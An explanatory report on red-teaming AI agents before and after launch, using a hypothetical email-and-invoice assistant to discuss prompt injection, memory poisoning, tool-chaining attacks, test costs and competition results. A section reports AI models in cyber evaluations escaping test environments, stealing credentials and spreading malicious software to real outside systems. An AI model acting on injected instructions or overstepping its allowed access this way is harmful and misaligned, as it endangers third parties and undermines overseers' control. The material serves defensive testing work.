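# Security testing of AI agents before and after launch: what it costs and when to do it

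## What is tested when an AI agent is tested for security, and at what points?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment service, to take actions for a user. The core of security testing for agents is red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Testers can start while the agent is still being designed, continue before and after launch, and test again whenever someone changes or repairs it. Their access to the agent and the harm a missed weakness could cause vary between these points.

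The newest official definition of an agent in the United States stands in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the national standards institute and two security agencies. There an agent system is at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. (The guide has "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write AI. A recent executive order requires the term of federal agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

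Engineers call the software around the model a harness or a scaffold, and they disagree on the difference. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, defines scaffolding as the material the model works from (its instructions and tool descriptions) and the harness as the program that runs the model. It also gives a broader definition, in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader definition is more convenient for security, and under it the harness gives the model its tools, permissions, memory and instructions.

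The model itself only takes in text and produces text. When it "calls a tool", it writes a structured request. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again. This loop continues until the task is finished or the harness stops it.

### An assistant that reads email and pays invoices

For example, the owner of a small company might connect an AI assistant to her mailbox. The assistant reads incoming mail, sends messages in her name and pays invoices from the company's account. It keeps notes between sessions, such as the bank details of regular suppliers. The firm that sells the assistant (the deployer) wrote the harness but rents the model from another company (the model supplier).

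On a normal Friday, the owner asks the agent to pay the week's invoices. The harness gives the model her request, the deployer's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model requests a mailbox search, reads the emails it returns, and requests a payment to the account number on each invoice.

Suppose an attacker writes in one email, in white letters on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and all open invoices should be paid to a new account. The owner doesn't see this line, but the model reads it with the rest of the email. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes an agent follow the attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent, and indirect when the attacker hides it in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

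*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents are vulnerable to hijacking because they generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input, with no clear separation between them. Each test scenario pairs a legitimate user task, such as paying the invoices, with an injection task, such as paying the attacker. The hijacking counts as successful if the agent completes the injection task.

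Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. The figure means little without the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts. Suppose testers write 20 hostile emails and try each one ten times. If ten of the emails each produce a wrong payment twice, the attack success rate is 20 in 200, or 10%, even though half of the emails worked at least once. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), recommends running several trials per case and using a worst-case count, in which a case counts as a success for the attacker if any of its runs succeeds. An average also hides severity, because a stray harmless email and the theft of all the owner's files each count as one success. For this reason, CAISI advises reporting the rate for each injection task as well.

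### What an attacker can reach

The model is the obvious target. An attacker looks for wording that the model will treat as a command, and a tester needs only access to the model to look for the same wording.

The deployer's standing instructions, such as a rule never to pay a new supplier without asking, are also a target. The model reads the rule as text alongside the attacker's text, and nothing forces it to follow the rule instead of the attacker's text. Testers writing on Mondaq, who sell this kind of assessment, describe products that keep their safety rules in a configuration file the agent can rewrite.

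A tool's security depends largely on the parameters it accepts. If a payment tool accepts any account number rather than only approved payees, the model decides who can be paid. Tools can also create risks in combination. Reading the mailbox and sending a message are each harmless alone, but together they let the assistant find a login code and forward it to a stranger. Dehghantanha calls this pattern a cross-tool pivot and notes that each step looks benign, which makes the pattern hard to detect.

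If an AI agent has memory, an attack in one session can take effect in a later one. For example, an email can plant a false bank account number in an assistant's notes in March and divert a payment in April, even if the owner has since deleted the email. A test that ends with the first session covers only the planting. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a method for automated attacks on general-purpose assistants, scores the planting of a malicious instruction separately from its later effect.

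How much damage any of this does depends on the assistant's permissions. The attacker isn't authorized to pay from the company's account, but the assistant is, so the attacker only needs to steer it. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness between agents, where one with few privileges gets another with more to act for it. They wrote the paper on behalf of Perplexity, which has its own agent products, in response to a NIST request for information.

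Testing also covers the surrounding application, which includes the login page, the web interface, the address at which the harness receives messages, and plug-ins from other companies. Weaknesses in this layer can be conventional software flaws. Li and colleagues cite a recorded flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after one click and did not involve the model's behaviour.

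Testing only the model means typing hostile prompts and reading the answers. For the email assistant, this leaves out the payee list, the notes, the access rights, the login page and the plug-ins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red teaming a model, which tries to elicit harmful text, from red teaming an agent, which tries to elicit harmful actions through a sequence of inputs. Only the agent test catches an agent that replies politely while sending data out through a tool.

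The tester therefore has to check the effects of the agent's actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes between a run's transcript and its outcome. The transcript is the full record of outputs and tool calls, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the email assistant, the tester has to check the bank ledger and the log of outgoing mail rather than rely on the assistant's closing message to the owner.

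Anthropic also states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. So a supplier's good result for a model does not apply to every assistant built on it. A harness with a payee list can limit the financial harm from a model that is easily tricked, while a poorly designed harness can make even a resistant model dangerous. The supplier's test helps a deployer choose a model, but it cannot show whether a particular assistant, with its tools and access to a bank account, is safe to release.

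No single method suits every layer. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) uses fixed rules to scan infrastructure, checking which software runs and whether outsiders can reach it. It reserves red teaming for vulnerabilities that appear only at runtime.

### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A tester of ordinary software expects a bug to come back when she repeats the input. Language models are probabilistic, so the same email can fail to hijack the assistant at nine o'clock and succeed at ten. One blocked attack is weak evidence. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

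1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10%, the chance of at least one success is about 65% after ten attempts and 93% after 25. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an attacker who can send another email for free has good reason to keep trying, and the owner needs the assistant to resist every attempt. Testers therefore repeat each case, and Dehghantanha advises them to reset the agent's state between trials so that one attempt does not affect the next. For memory attacks, the reset belongs after the whole sequence, because planting the malicious content and triggering it later have to happen in the same state.

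The second difficulty is that the attacks are written in natural language. In injection attacks on earlier software, a visitor could, for example, type commands into a web form that passed them straight to a database, and programmers responded by strictly separating code from data. Li and colleagues argue that language models have no such binary distinction, because plain text can function as code. An attacker can rephrase the white-on-white line, translate it, present it as a notice from the bank or spread it over two emails. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists efficient coverage of this "enormous space" of attacks among the field's open problems.

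Testers cannot try every possible attack, so a clean result means only that particular people found nothing with the time and skill they had. A static test set is a fixed collection of known attacks that testers run unchanged against each system, so it checks for the same weaknesses every time. A real attacker revises the text after seeing how the target responds, which is called an adaptive attack.

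The deployer can remove part of the problem by moving decisions out of the model. The harness can refuse any payment to an unapproved account, whatever the model requests, and a tester can check that refusal as she would check any other program and get the same result each time. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted source of proposals and keeping the part that executes them deterministic and verifiable. This works well for account numbers but less well for the content of an email, because the harness has no list of acceptable sentences to compare it against.

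Finally, the tested agent can change while the deployer does nothing. The harness calls the model over a network by name, and the supplier decides which version that name refers to. Some suppliers let a deployer stay on a dated version, but they eventually retire old versions. The model that reads the emails and requests the payments may therefore have changed since the last test, even if the deployer's code has not. Companies that run connected tools can change those too. For this reason, Dehghantanha wants every test report to identify the agent version, the instructions and the list of tools, so that a later reader can tell what the testers attacked.

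### The points at which testing can happen

Six points recur in the life of an agent. The table gives the usual arrangement for the email assistant.

| Point | Who tests, and with what access | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The deployer's engineers examine the planned tools and permissions. There may be no running agent yet. | No user is exposed, but decisions about access set the limit on what a later attack can do. |
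| Before launch | The deployer's staff or hired testers attack a copy with a fake mailbox and a dummy bank account, often with the code and instructions open to them. | The decision to launch. A weakness they miss, or one that exists only in the real setting, goes out to users. |
| Staged release | The deployer admits a small group of users or restricts the permissions, and its staff and testers watch and attack that version. | Real data and money, within the limits of the group or the restriction. |
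| Production | Monitoring staff see the logs. Hired testers, and outsiders under a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay for reported weaknesses), mostly have the access of an ordinary user. | Every user's mailbox and account. Attackers are working on the same system, and a careless test can do damage itself. |
| After a change | The deployer repeats earlier tests and adds new ones for the new model, tool or instruction, ideally on a copy. | Users already rely on the agent, and the earlier result may no longer describe it. |
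| After a fix | The deployer, sometimes with the person who found the weakness, runs the recorded attack again unchanged (a replay) and then tries variations. | Users may trust a repair that stops only one wording of the attack. |

At the design stage, a reviewer can already measure what Dehghantanha calls the privilege-escalation distance. The reviewer draws the parts of the system as points, draws an arrow wherever one part can influence another, and counts the arrows on the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action. In the email assistant, the path runs from the email to the model's input, then to the model, and then to the payment tool, so the distance is three. Requiring the owner to approve each payment makes it four. The measure treats all barriers as equal, so the approval step increases the distance even if the owner approves everything without reading it, which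 hardly improves her safety.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers attacked experimental agents, describes the aim of testing a running copy as finding "unknown unknowns" and system-level vulnerabilities before large-scale deployment. A tester who can read the code and instructions can look directly for missing limits. Giving a tester only the chat window or an email address shows how far an ordinary outsider would get. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers red-team their control measures with both people and AI systems before deploying them, and use AI systems as attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

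Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, published by ASD's ACSC as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance calls for testing and red teaming throughout a system's life. It also calls for starting with lower-risk tasks and widening the agent's autonomy only as its security controls mature. The email assistant might spend its first weeks drafting replies that the owner sends herself. Later it could send messages on its own, and after that pay known suppliers up to a fixed sum. Each step gives attackers a new target, so the deployer has to test again after each one.

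After developers fix a weakness found in production, they keep the successful attack as a regression test that every later version must pass. Anthropic expects agents to pass such tests nearly every time, so a drop in the score signals that something has broken. For the email assistant, the invoice with white-on-white text would become one of these tests, and developers would run it several times because a single refusal could be luck.

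## What does a security test before launch cost?

Before launch, testers attack a copy of the agent. The deployer pays for that copy, the testers' time and the model calls. Someone also has to check which reported weaknesses are real, and the launch may have to wait until that is done. Published figures mostly cover the model calls, because those are easiest to count.

A rough estimate of the total needs five quantities:

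*C* = *F* + *n* × *c* + *h* × *w*

Here *F* is the fixed cost of building the test environment, *n* the number of runs, *c* the cost of the model calls in one run, *h* the hours of expert work and *w* the cost of one hour of that work. The table applies the formula, with illustrative inputs, to the assistant that reads email and pays invoices.

| Part | Illustrative input | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment (*F*) | 80 hours of engineering at $100, for a fake mailbox, a dummy bank and a program that resets both | $8,000 |
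| Model calls (*n* × *c*) | 300 hostile emails, ten runs each, at $0.50 a run | $1,500 |
| Expert work (*h* × *w*) | 35 hours to write the attacks and the report, 25 hours to read 300 flagged runs, at $100 | $6,000 |
| Total | | $15,500 |

Model calls make up about a tenth of this total. Doubling the number of runs would cost the deployer another $1,500 for model calls. It would also double the number of flagged runs, adding $2,500 for an expert to read them. Each extra run therefore costs about $1.33, including 83 cents for the expert's time.

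The formula leaves out the cost of delay. If the assistant would earn the firm $5,000 a week (again an invented figure), a test that delays the launch by three weeks costs another $15,000 in postponed income, almost as much as the test itself. The firm can avoid this cost by scheduling the test while it finishes other work the launch requires, such as the billing system.

### Building the test environment

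Happe and Cito (2026) describe what a realistic target requires in a neighbouring field, penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a computer system or network with its owner's permission. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, they let language models attack a publicly available practice copy of an office network, made up of five virtual Windows machines. The practice network and the attacking machine together need at least 48 GB of memory and about 190 GB of disk space, and installation takes two to three hours. The trial Windows licences expire after 180 days. Microsoft had also withdrawn one of the programs in the installation recipe, so Happe and Cito had to change the recipe before it would run.

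The attacks also damage the network, so they advise rebuilding it after every run. Each of their runs lasted two hours, so rebuilding the network can take longer than the test itself unless the tester can restore a saved copy.

Testing the email assistant doesn't require a Windows network, but the assistant's notes must be emptied, the mailbox restored and the dummy money put back after each run. An engineer can write a program to do this once and run it thousands of times at almost no cost, so the work of writing it belongs in *F*.

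Getting access to the agent can add to the cost. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, reviewed ten tools that they had tried to build into Inspectra, their automated penetration-testing platform. They report that programs that scan a running web application commonly finish without an error but miss everything behind the login page, because their designers expected a person to log in and pass the logged-in session to the scanner. A separate program that operates a browser can log in instead, unless the login requires a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. The email assistant sits behind a login, so its deployer either builds a separate way in for the test or pays someone to log in by hand.

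### Model calls

An automated test may involve paying for three models: one that writes the attack, the target that responds to it, and one that grades the result. Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* gives prices for testing Omega, the firm's own sales agent, which uses tools, with Promptfoo, an open-source red-teaming program. These are a vendor's figures, since Netguru builds software for clients. The overview lists nine full configurations, each based on a security framework, a standard or a law. The cheapest costs about $273 for 5,460 attack attempts, and the most expensive costs $1,239 for 24,780. Reduced versions of five of them, with fewer test cases and only three attack strategies, cost $61 to $127 and take 17 to 33 minutes.

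Netguru estimated these prices by assuming that each attempt uses about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words, the unit in which suppliers charge) and that a million tokens cost $10, which makes five cents an attempt. Every full configuration has 420 attempts per attack module, the part of Promptfoo that generates one kind of attack. Each of the nine prices is therefore $21 times the number of modules, and together they are little more informative than one price. Netguru does not report staff hours or how many weaknesses its tests found. Its setup commands include a setting for mock services, so the agent probably did not incur the charges from outside companies that it would in real use.

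Testing may also require a paid licence. According to Noumi and colleagues, Promptfoo's free tier allows 10,000 attempts a month. If Promptfoo and Netguru count attempts the same way, four of the nine full configurations would exceed that limit in a single run.

The assumption of 5,000 tokens looks low for the email assistant, because the model rereads all the earlier text at every step. Suppose the deployer's instructions and the tool descriptions take up 3,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,500 tokens of emails and tool results. The model reads 3,000 tokens at the first step, 4,500 at the second and 10,500 at the sixth. The total over six steps is 40,500 tokens, which costs about 40 cents at Netguru's price. Adding ten cents for the attacking and grading models gives the 50 cents a run in the worked example. A run would cost less if the supplier charged less for text the model has already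 read, and more if it involved a long email thread.

Costs also vary between runs of the same test. Happe and Cito ran one test six times against a practice network, using OpenAI's o1 to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plan, with a two-hour limit for each run. The mean cost was $23.28, but individual runs ranged from $9.30 to $35.68. A budget based on a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

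The choice of model makes a larger difference. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) gives running costs from $0.10 to $11.64 for the same penetration-testing program with different models. The range is presumably per hour, since the upper figure is exactly half of $23.28. The paper also mentions anecdotal bills of thousands of dollars for a few hours with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to current prices.

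Testers can keep the bill down by giving the hardest work to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Noumi and colleagues express the saving in a formula. If a share *f* of the tokens goes to the expensive model, and that model costs *r* times as much as the cheap one, spending falls to

*f* + (1 − *f*) / *r*

of what it would be with the expensive model alone. At a price ratio of five, the tester halves the bill by keeping the expensive model's share at 37.5%. The saving disappears if the harness resends every failed request to the expensive model, a mistake they admit to having made.

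A time limit also matters, because some attack tools keep searching for as long as they can. Noumi and colleagues had one scan run for six hours, though it normally finished within one. They calculate the best time limit as *αv*/*c*, where *v* is the value of a completed run, *c* is here the cost of each minute, and *α* is lower when very long runs are more common. If *α* is 1, a completed run is worth $20 and each minute costs 50 cents, the best limit is 40 minutes. The formula depends on a particular mathematical model of running times, and a deployer would have to estimate *α* from its own logs.

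### Expert time

Experts spend much of their time choosing attacks, writing the code that runs them and sorting the output. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) claim that an AI agent can reduce this work from weeks to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, the security firm that makes the agent, so this too is a vendor's result. An operator described 68 harmful goals in ordinary language, such as getting the target to write a phishing email. The agent then chose the attack methods, ran them and scored the replies. In about three hours it carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 attempts, and the operator wrote no code.

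The target was Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, with no mailbox, payment tool or other tools, so nobody had to build a realistic environment, the largest item in the worked example. Dheekonda and colleagues give no dollar cost and have no measured baseline for the "weeks", and they write that a comprehensive assessment takes days. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer and stronger ones. Dheekonda told the same outlet that skilled humans still do better with new kinds of attack and with targets that have little attack history.

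The reported attack success rate of 85% should also be treated with caution. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but the same results list 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 of the findings came from attacks that the target refused, and an operator who reviewed every finding would spend part of the saved time reading refusals. Counting only full successes gives a rate of 59.5%.

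In the study, the choice of attack method changed the number of paid attempts against the target by a factor of about three. Tree of Attacks with Pruning needed an average of 25.4 attempts per goal, while Graph of Attacks with Pruning needed 8.6 and succeeded about as often.

Automation saves less work when the attack has to fit a particular agent. Noumi and colleagues found that most red-teaming programs accept only a short description of the target, so the attacks they generate suit a generic assistant. The researchers expect a practitioner to supply the missing information, such as that the assistant pays invoices on Fridays, keeps suppliers' bank details in its notes and trusts the owner's accountant. The 35 hours in the worked example include this work.

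In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, took part in two configurations, one using only GPT-5 and the other combining models from three developers. The table compares their hourly costs with the one from the practice network.

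| Attacker | Cost per hour | How measured | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o | $11.64 | Happe and Cito: model calls, mean of six two-hour runs | Hardware, installation and rebuilding |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18.21 | Lin and colleagues: model calls over 16 hours | Supervisors and the checking of findings |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $59 | Lin and colleagues: model calls over 16 hours | Supervisors and the checking of findings |
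| Human, by salary | About $60 | Lin and colleagues: average US salary of $125,034 a year | The employer's other costs and a testing firm's margin |
| Human, by fee | About $200 | A flat fee of $2,000 to each participant, divided by ten hours | Recruitment and the checking of findings |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second in Lin and colleagues' comparison cost $59 an hour, about the same as a human on an average salary. A different version cost $18 an hour, but it came seventh out of fifteen, and only six of the eleven weaknesses it reported were real. The abstract mentions second place and the $18 price close together, which can make it seem that they belong to the same version.

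The AI figures also exclude supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. If one supervisor costs $60 an hour, the $18-an-hour agent costs $78 an hour with supervision. The actual cost was probably lower because the research team's observers were students, and it would fall further if one supervisor could watch several agents at once.

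The figure for human testers, however, is probably too low for a deployer who hires outside testers. Lin and colleagues paid about $200 an hour, more than three times the hourly salary they used in the comparison. They note that most penetration tests last one or two weeks. One person working 40 to 80 hours would cost $2,400 to $4,800 by salary, or $8,000 to $16,000 at the fee they paid. These totals are calculated from the study's rates, not quoted by a testing firm.

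The comparison has other limits. Ten people are too few for a statistical test, and the university's defenders knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The wages and rankings also may not apply to a test of the email assistant, because the target was a network, and an expert who can break into one may have little practice writing emails that mislead a language model.

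### Checking the findings

An automated test can produce hundreds of reports in an afternoon, and false ones take as much work to read as true ones. For example, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code, but the server had only sent it back to the login page.

The problem gets worse when successful attacks are rare. Noumi and colleagues illustrate this with a simple grader that searches replies for typical phrases. They assume, based on their experience with common graders rather than on measurements, that it recognises 90% of successful attacks but also wrongly flags 30% of failed attacks, and that 5% of all attacks succeed. Out of 1,000 attacks, the grader then flags 45 of the 50 that succeed and 285 of the 950 that fail. An expert has to read all 330 reports, and only about one in seven describes a successful attack.

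At these rates, the 3,000 runs in the worked example would produce 990 flagged runs instead of 300. Reading them at five minutes each would take 82.5 hours and cost $8,250 instead of $2,500. The test's total cost would rise from $15,500 to $21,250 with the same number of attacks.

Noumi and colleagues recommend sending the flagged runs to another, more careful grading model before a person sees them. If it accepts 85% of the real successes and 10% of the rest, about 67 of the 330 reports remain, and 57% of those are real. This check takes 330 more model calls and wrongly rejects about seven real successes. It also helps less if the two graders make the same mistakes. If the deployer uses the same model for both, with slightly different instructions, both will tend to accept the same false reports.

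For the email assistant, a better test environment takes more engineering at the start but can remove much of this reading later. A short program can check the dummy bank's ledger for wrong payments. Testers can also plant an invented login code in the mailbox and search all outgoing messages for it. But a model or a person still has to judge some harms, such as a message that gives away a confidential negotiation in new words, because there is no fixed string to search for.

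Some test runs have no clear result, for example because the supplier's filter cut off the reply. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT, a red-teaming toolkit from Microsoft, recorded such cases as failed attacks. This saves reading time but makes the agent look safer than it is, since a filter is more likely to cut off a reply when the attack is working. They want programs to report these runs separately. A careful deployer then has to pay to repeat or read them.

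### One-time and recurring costs

Part of the cost recurs with every test. Noumi and colleagues scored their ten tools from 0 to 4 on four kinds of effort. Engineers integrate each tool with the automated system once. Sales and compliance staff obtain approvals and access for each customer, and lawyers settle permission for each test. Maintenance is ongoing because the tools keep changing.

All ten tools have a free version, so price hardly distinguishes them. Promptfoo scored 1 for engineering effort but 3 for organisational effort. PyRIT scored 3 for engineering and the maximum of 4 for maintenance, because its developers still consider it unfinished and change its interfaces between minor releases. A tool for checking cloud accounts needs only one command, but in a large organisation the tester may wait weeks for permission to read the accounts. The researchers based the scores on their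 own judgement from building one product and did not convert them into money.

In the worked example, the $8,000 for the environment is mostly a one-time cost. A later test of the same size would cost $7,500 if the fake mailbox and dummy bank still matched the real services. Connecting the environment to a real bank's test system would make it more realistic, but the deployer might then need the bank's permission for each test.

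### Keeping the agent inside the test

A test environment also has to stop the agent from affecting anyone outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic searched its own records in response. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model got into the real systems of an outside organisation, and three organisations were affected in total.

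The model took passwords and other credentials from one of them and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used the credentials it found there to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining case, the model broke into a company's web application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

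The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside evaluation firm called Irregular, did have access because it was misconfigured. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month later, gives the models' behaviour more weight and names their recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task as one of the causes.

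Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests, and only after the runs had ended. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Finding such rare events requires reviewing every run, and preventing the harm requires monitoring each run while it is in progress.

Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. Internal evaluations resumed soon afterwards and external ones later, with both running under stricter rules by the end of August. Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on unreleased models for several weeks. The company told Axios that it used the training pauses to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments (*Anthropic paused some AI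 training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Axios also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This was not a cost of the incidents, because the wider security effort behind the move began in early April, months before anyone discovered the break-ins, according to Anthropic. It also says most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic has given the number of engineers but not the cost. If all 150 spent eight weeks on this work at the $100 an hour used above, it would cost $4.8 million.

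OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research but again gives no figure. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this on 18 August. The incident was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, so one failed test does not account for the whole delay.

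OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though the share varies widely between tasks. Monitoring also takes staff time. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with unreleased models and reduced safeguards to take further precautions. By default, they should use an isolated environment connected only to the model, and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should first let the model look for a way out under close human supervision, ideally inside another isolated environment. They should also make sure each task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the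 test environment. These precautions take hours of expert work before the test begins.

A closed network does not suit every test. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during an evaluation for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. When a test allows such access, the testers have to pay for monitoring that can recognise and stop actions outside the agreed scope. The incidents have also made later tests longer. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious, and it has added new checks, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

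These were mostly tests of offensive skill. The testers switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users, told the model to break into something and repeated the exercise many thousands of times. Such tests need much stronger isolation than a test of an office assistant. Anthropic does not require customers who use its models with the normal safeguards to follow its new rules.

The email assistant still needs some containment, because its testers are trying to make it send messages and move money. The copy should have no access to the real bank, and its outgoing mail should go to a local folder. The invented suppliers need names and addresses that belong to nobody, because in one of Anthropic's incidents the fictional target had the same name as a real website. If this takes an engineer two more days, it adds $1,600 to the fixed cost. Monitoring at OpenAI's rate of 20% would add at most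 $300 to the $1,500 for model calls.

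## How many weaknesses does a test before launch find for the money?

The test in the worked example makes 3,000 attempts and costs $15,500. If 8.5% of the attempts succeed, the deployer gets 255 successful attacks at about $61 each. If 0.5% succeed, it gets 15 at more than $1,000 each. These are the highest and lowest success rates for any model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition whose organisers counted every attempt.

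Much of the public evidence on this question comes from competitions because, as Gray Swan (2026) points out, AI developers keep much of their own test data private. Gray Swan, which runs the arena, also sells automated attacks and monitoring software, so it benefits when agents look vulnerable.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The first round lasted three weeks in late 2025. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Some agents handled email, shopping or smart homes, while others wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The participant wrote text for a place that outsiders can reach, such as an email or a web page, and the model responded with that text in view. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried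 out the harmful action and also hid it from the user.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, notes that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

The organisers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, in which the attacker gets one piece of text in front of the agent and cannot follow it up. Participants had advantages that someone emailing a false invoice to a stranger's assistant would not have. They could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked suppliers to switch off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs.

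But the bound applies only to these participants and to this definition of success, which requires concealment as well as a harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the test for concealment. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed, so the 0.5% success rate against it implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If the email assistant pays a thief, the money is lost even if its closing message mentions the payment.

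A stronger attacker can also find many more weaknesses. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and had it attack GPT-5.1 in a replica of the arena, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, against 13% for human red teamers. The comparison comes from OpenAI, and the coverage gives no number of attempts per scenario, so GPT-Red may simply have tried more often. Even so, many of the scenarios that the human red teamers failed to break were still vulnerable.

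The models in the first round date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The closest published rates for newer models come from a Gray Swan benchmark for the same kind of attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that 0.2% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

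These rates aren't directly comparable with the arena's, because the attacks differ. In another Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, about nine times its rate in the arena, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

### Prize money per success

The prize pool was $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per success. At a success rate *p*, a tester needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average, so the cost per success rises quickly as models improve. The table uses two prices per attempt, the arena's 15 cents and the $1.33 that each extra run costs in the worked example.

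| Success rate | Where it comes from | Attempts per success | Prize money at 15 cents | Cost at $1.33 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, arena | 12 | $1.76 | $16 |
| 3.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 32 | $4.84 | $43 |
| 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, arena | 200 | $30 | $266 |
| 0.2% | Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 500 | $75 | $665 |

The figures in the last column are lower than the costs at the start of this section because they leave out the test environment and the 35 hours spent writing attacks and the report.

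The route of the attack also affects how many weaknesses a test finds. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). At those rates, a tester would need about 2,000 attempts per success through the chat window, but only about 27 through emails, web pages and other outside content. A deployer with a small budget should therefore spend most of it testing attacks hidden in the content the agent reads.

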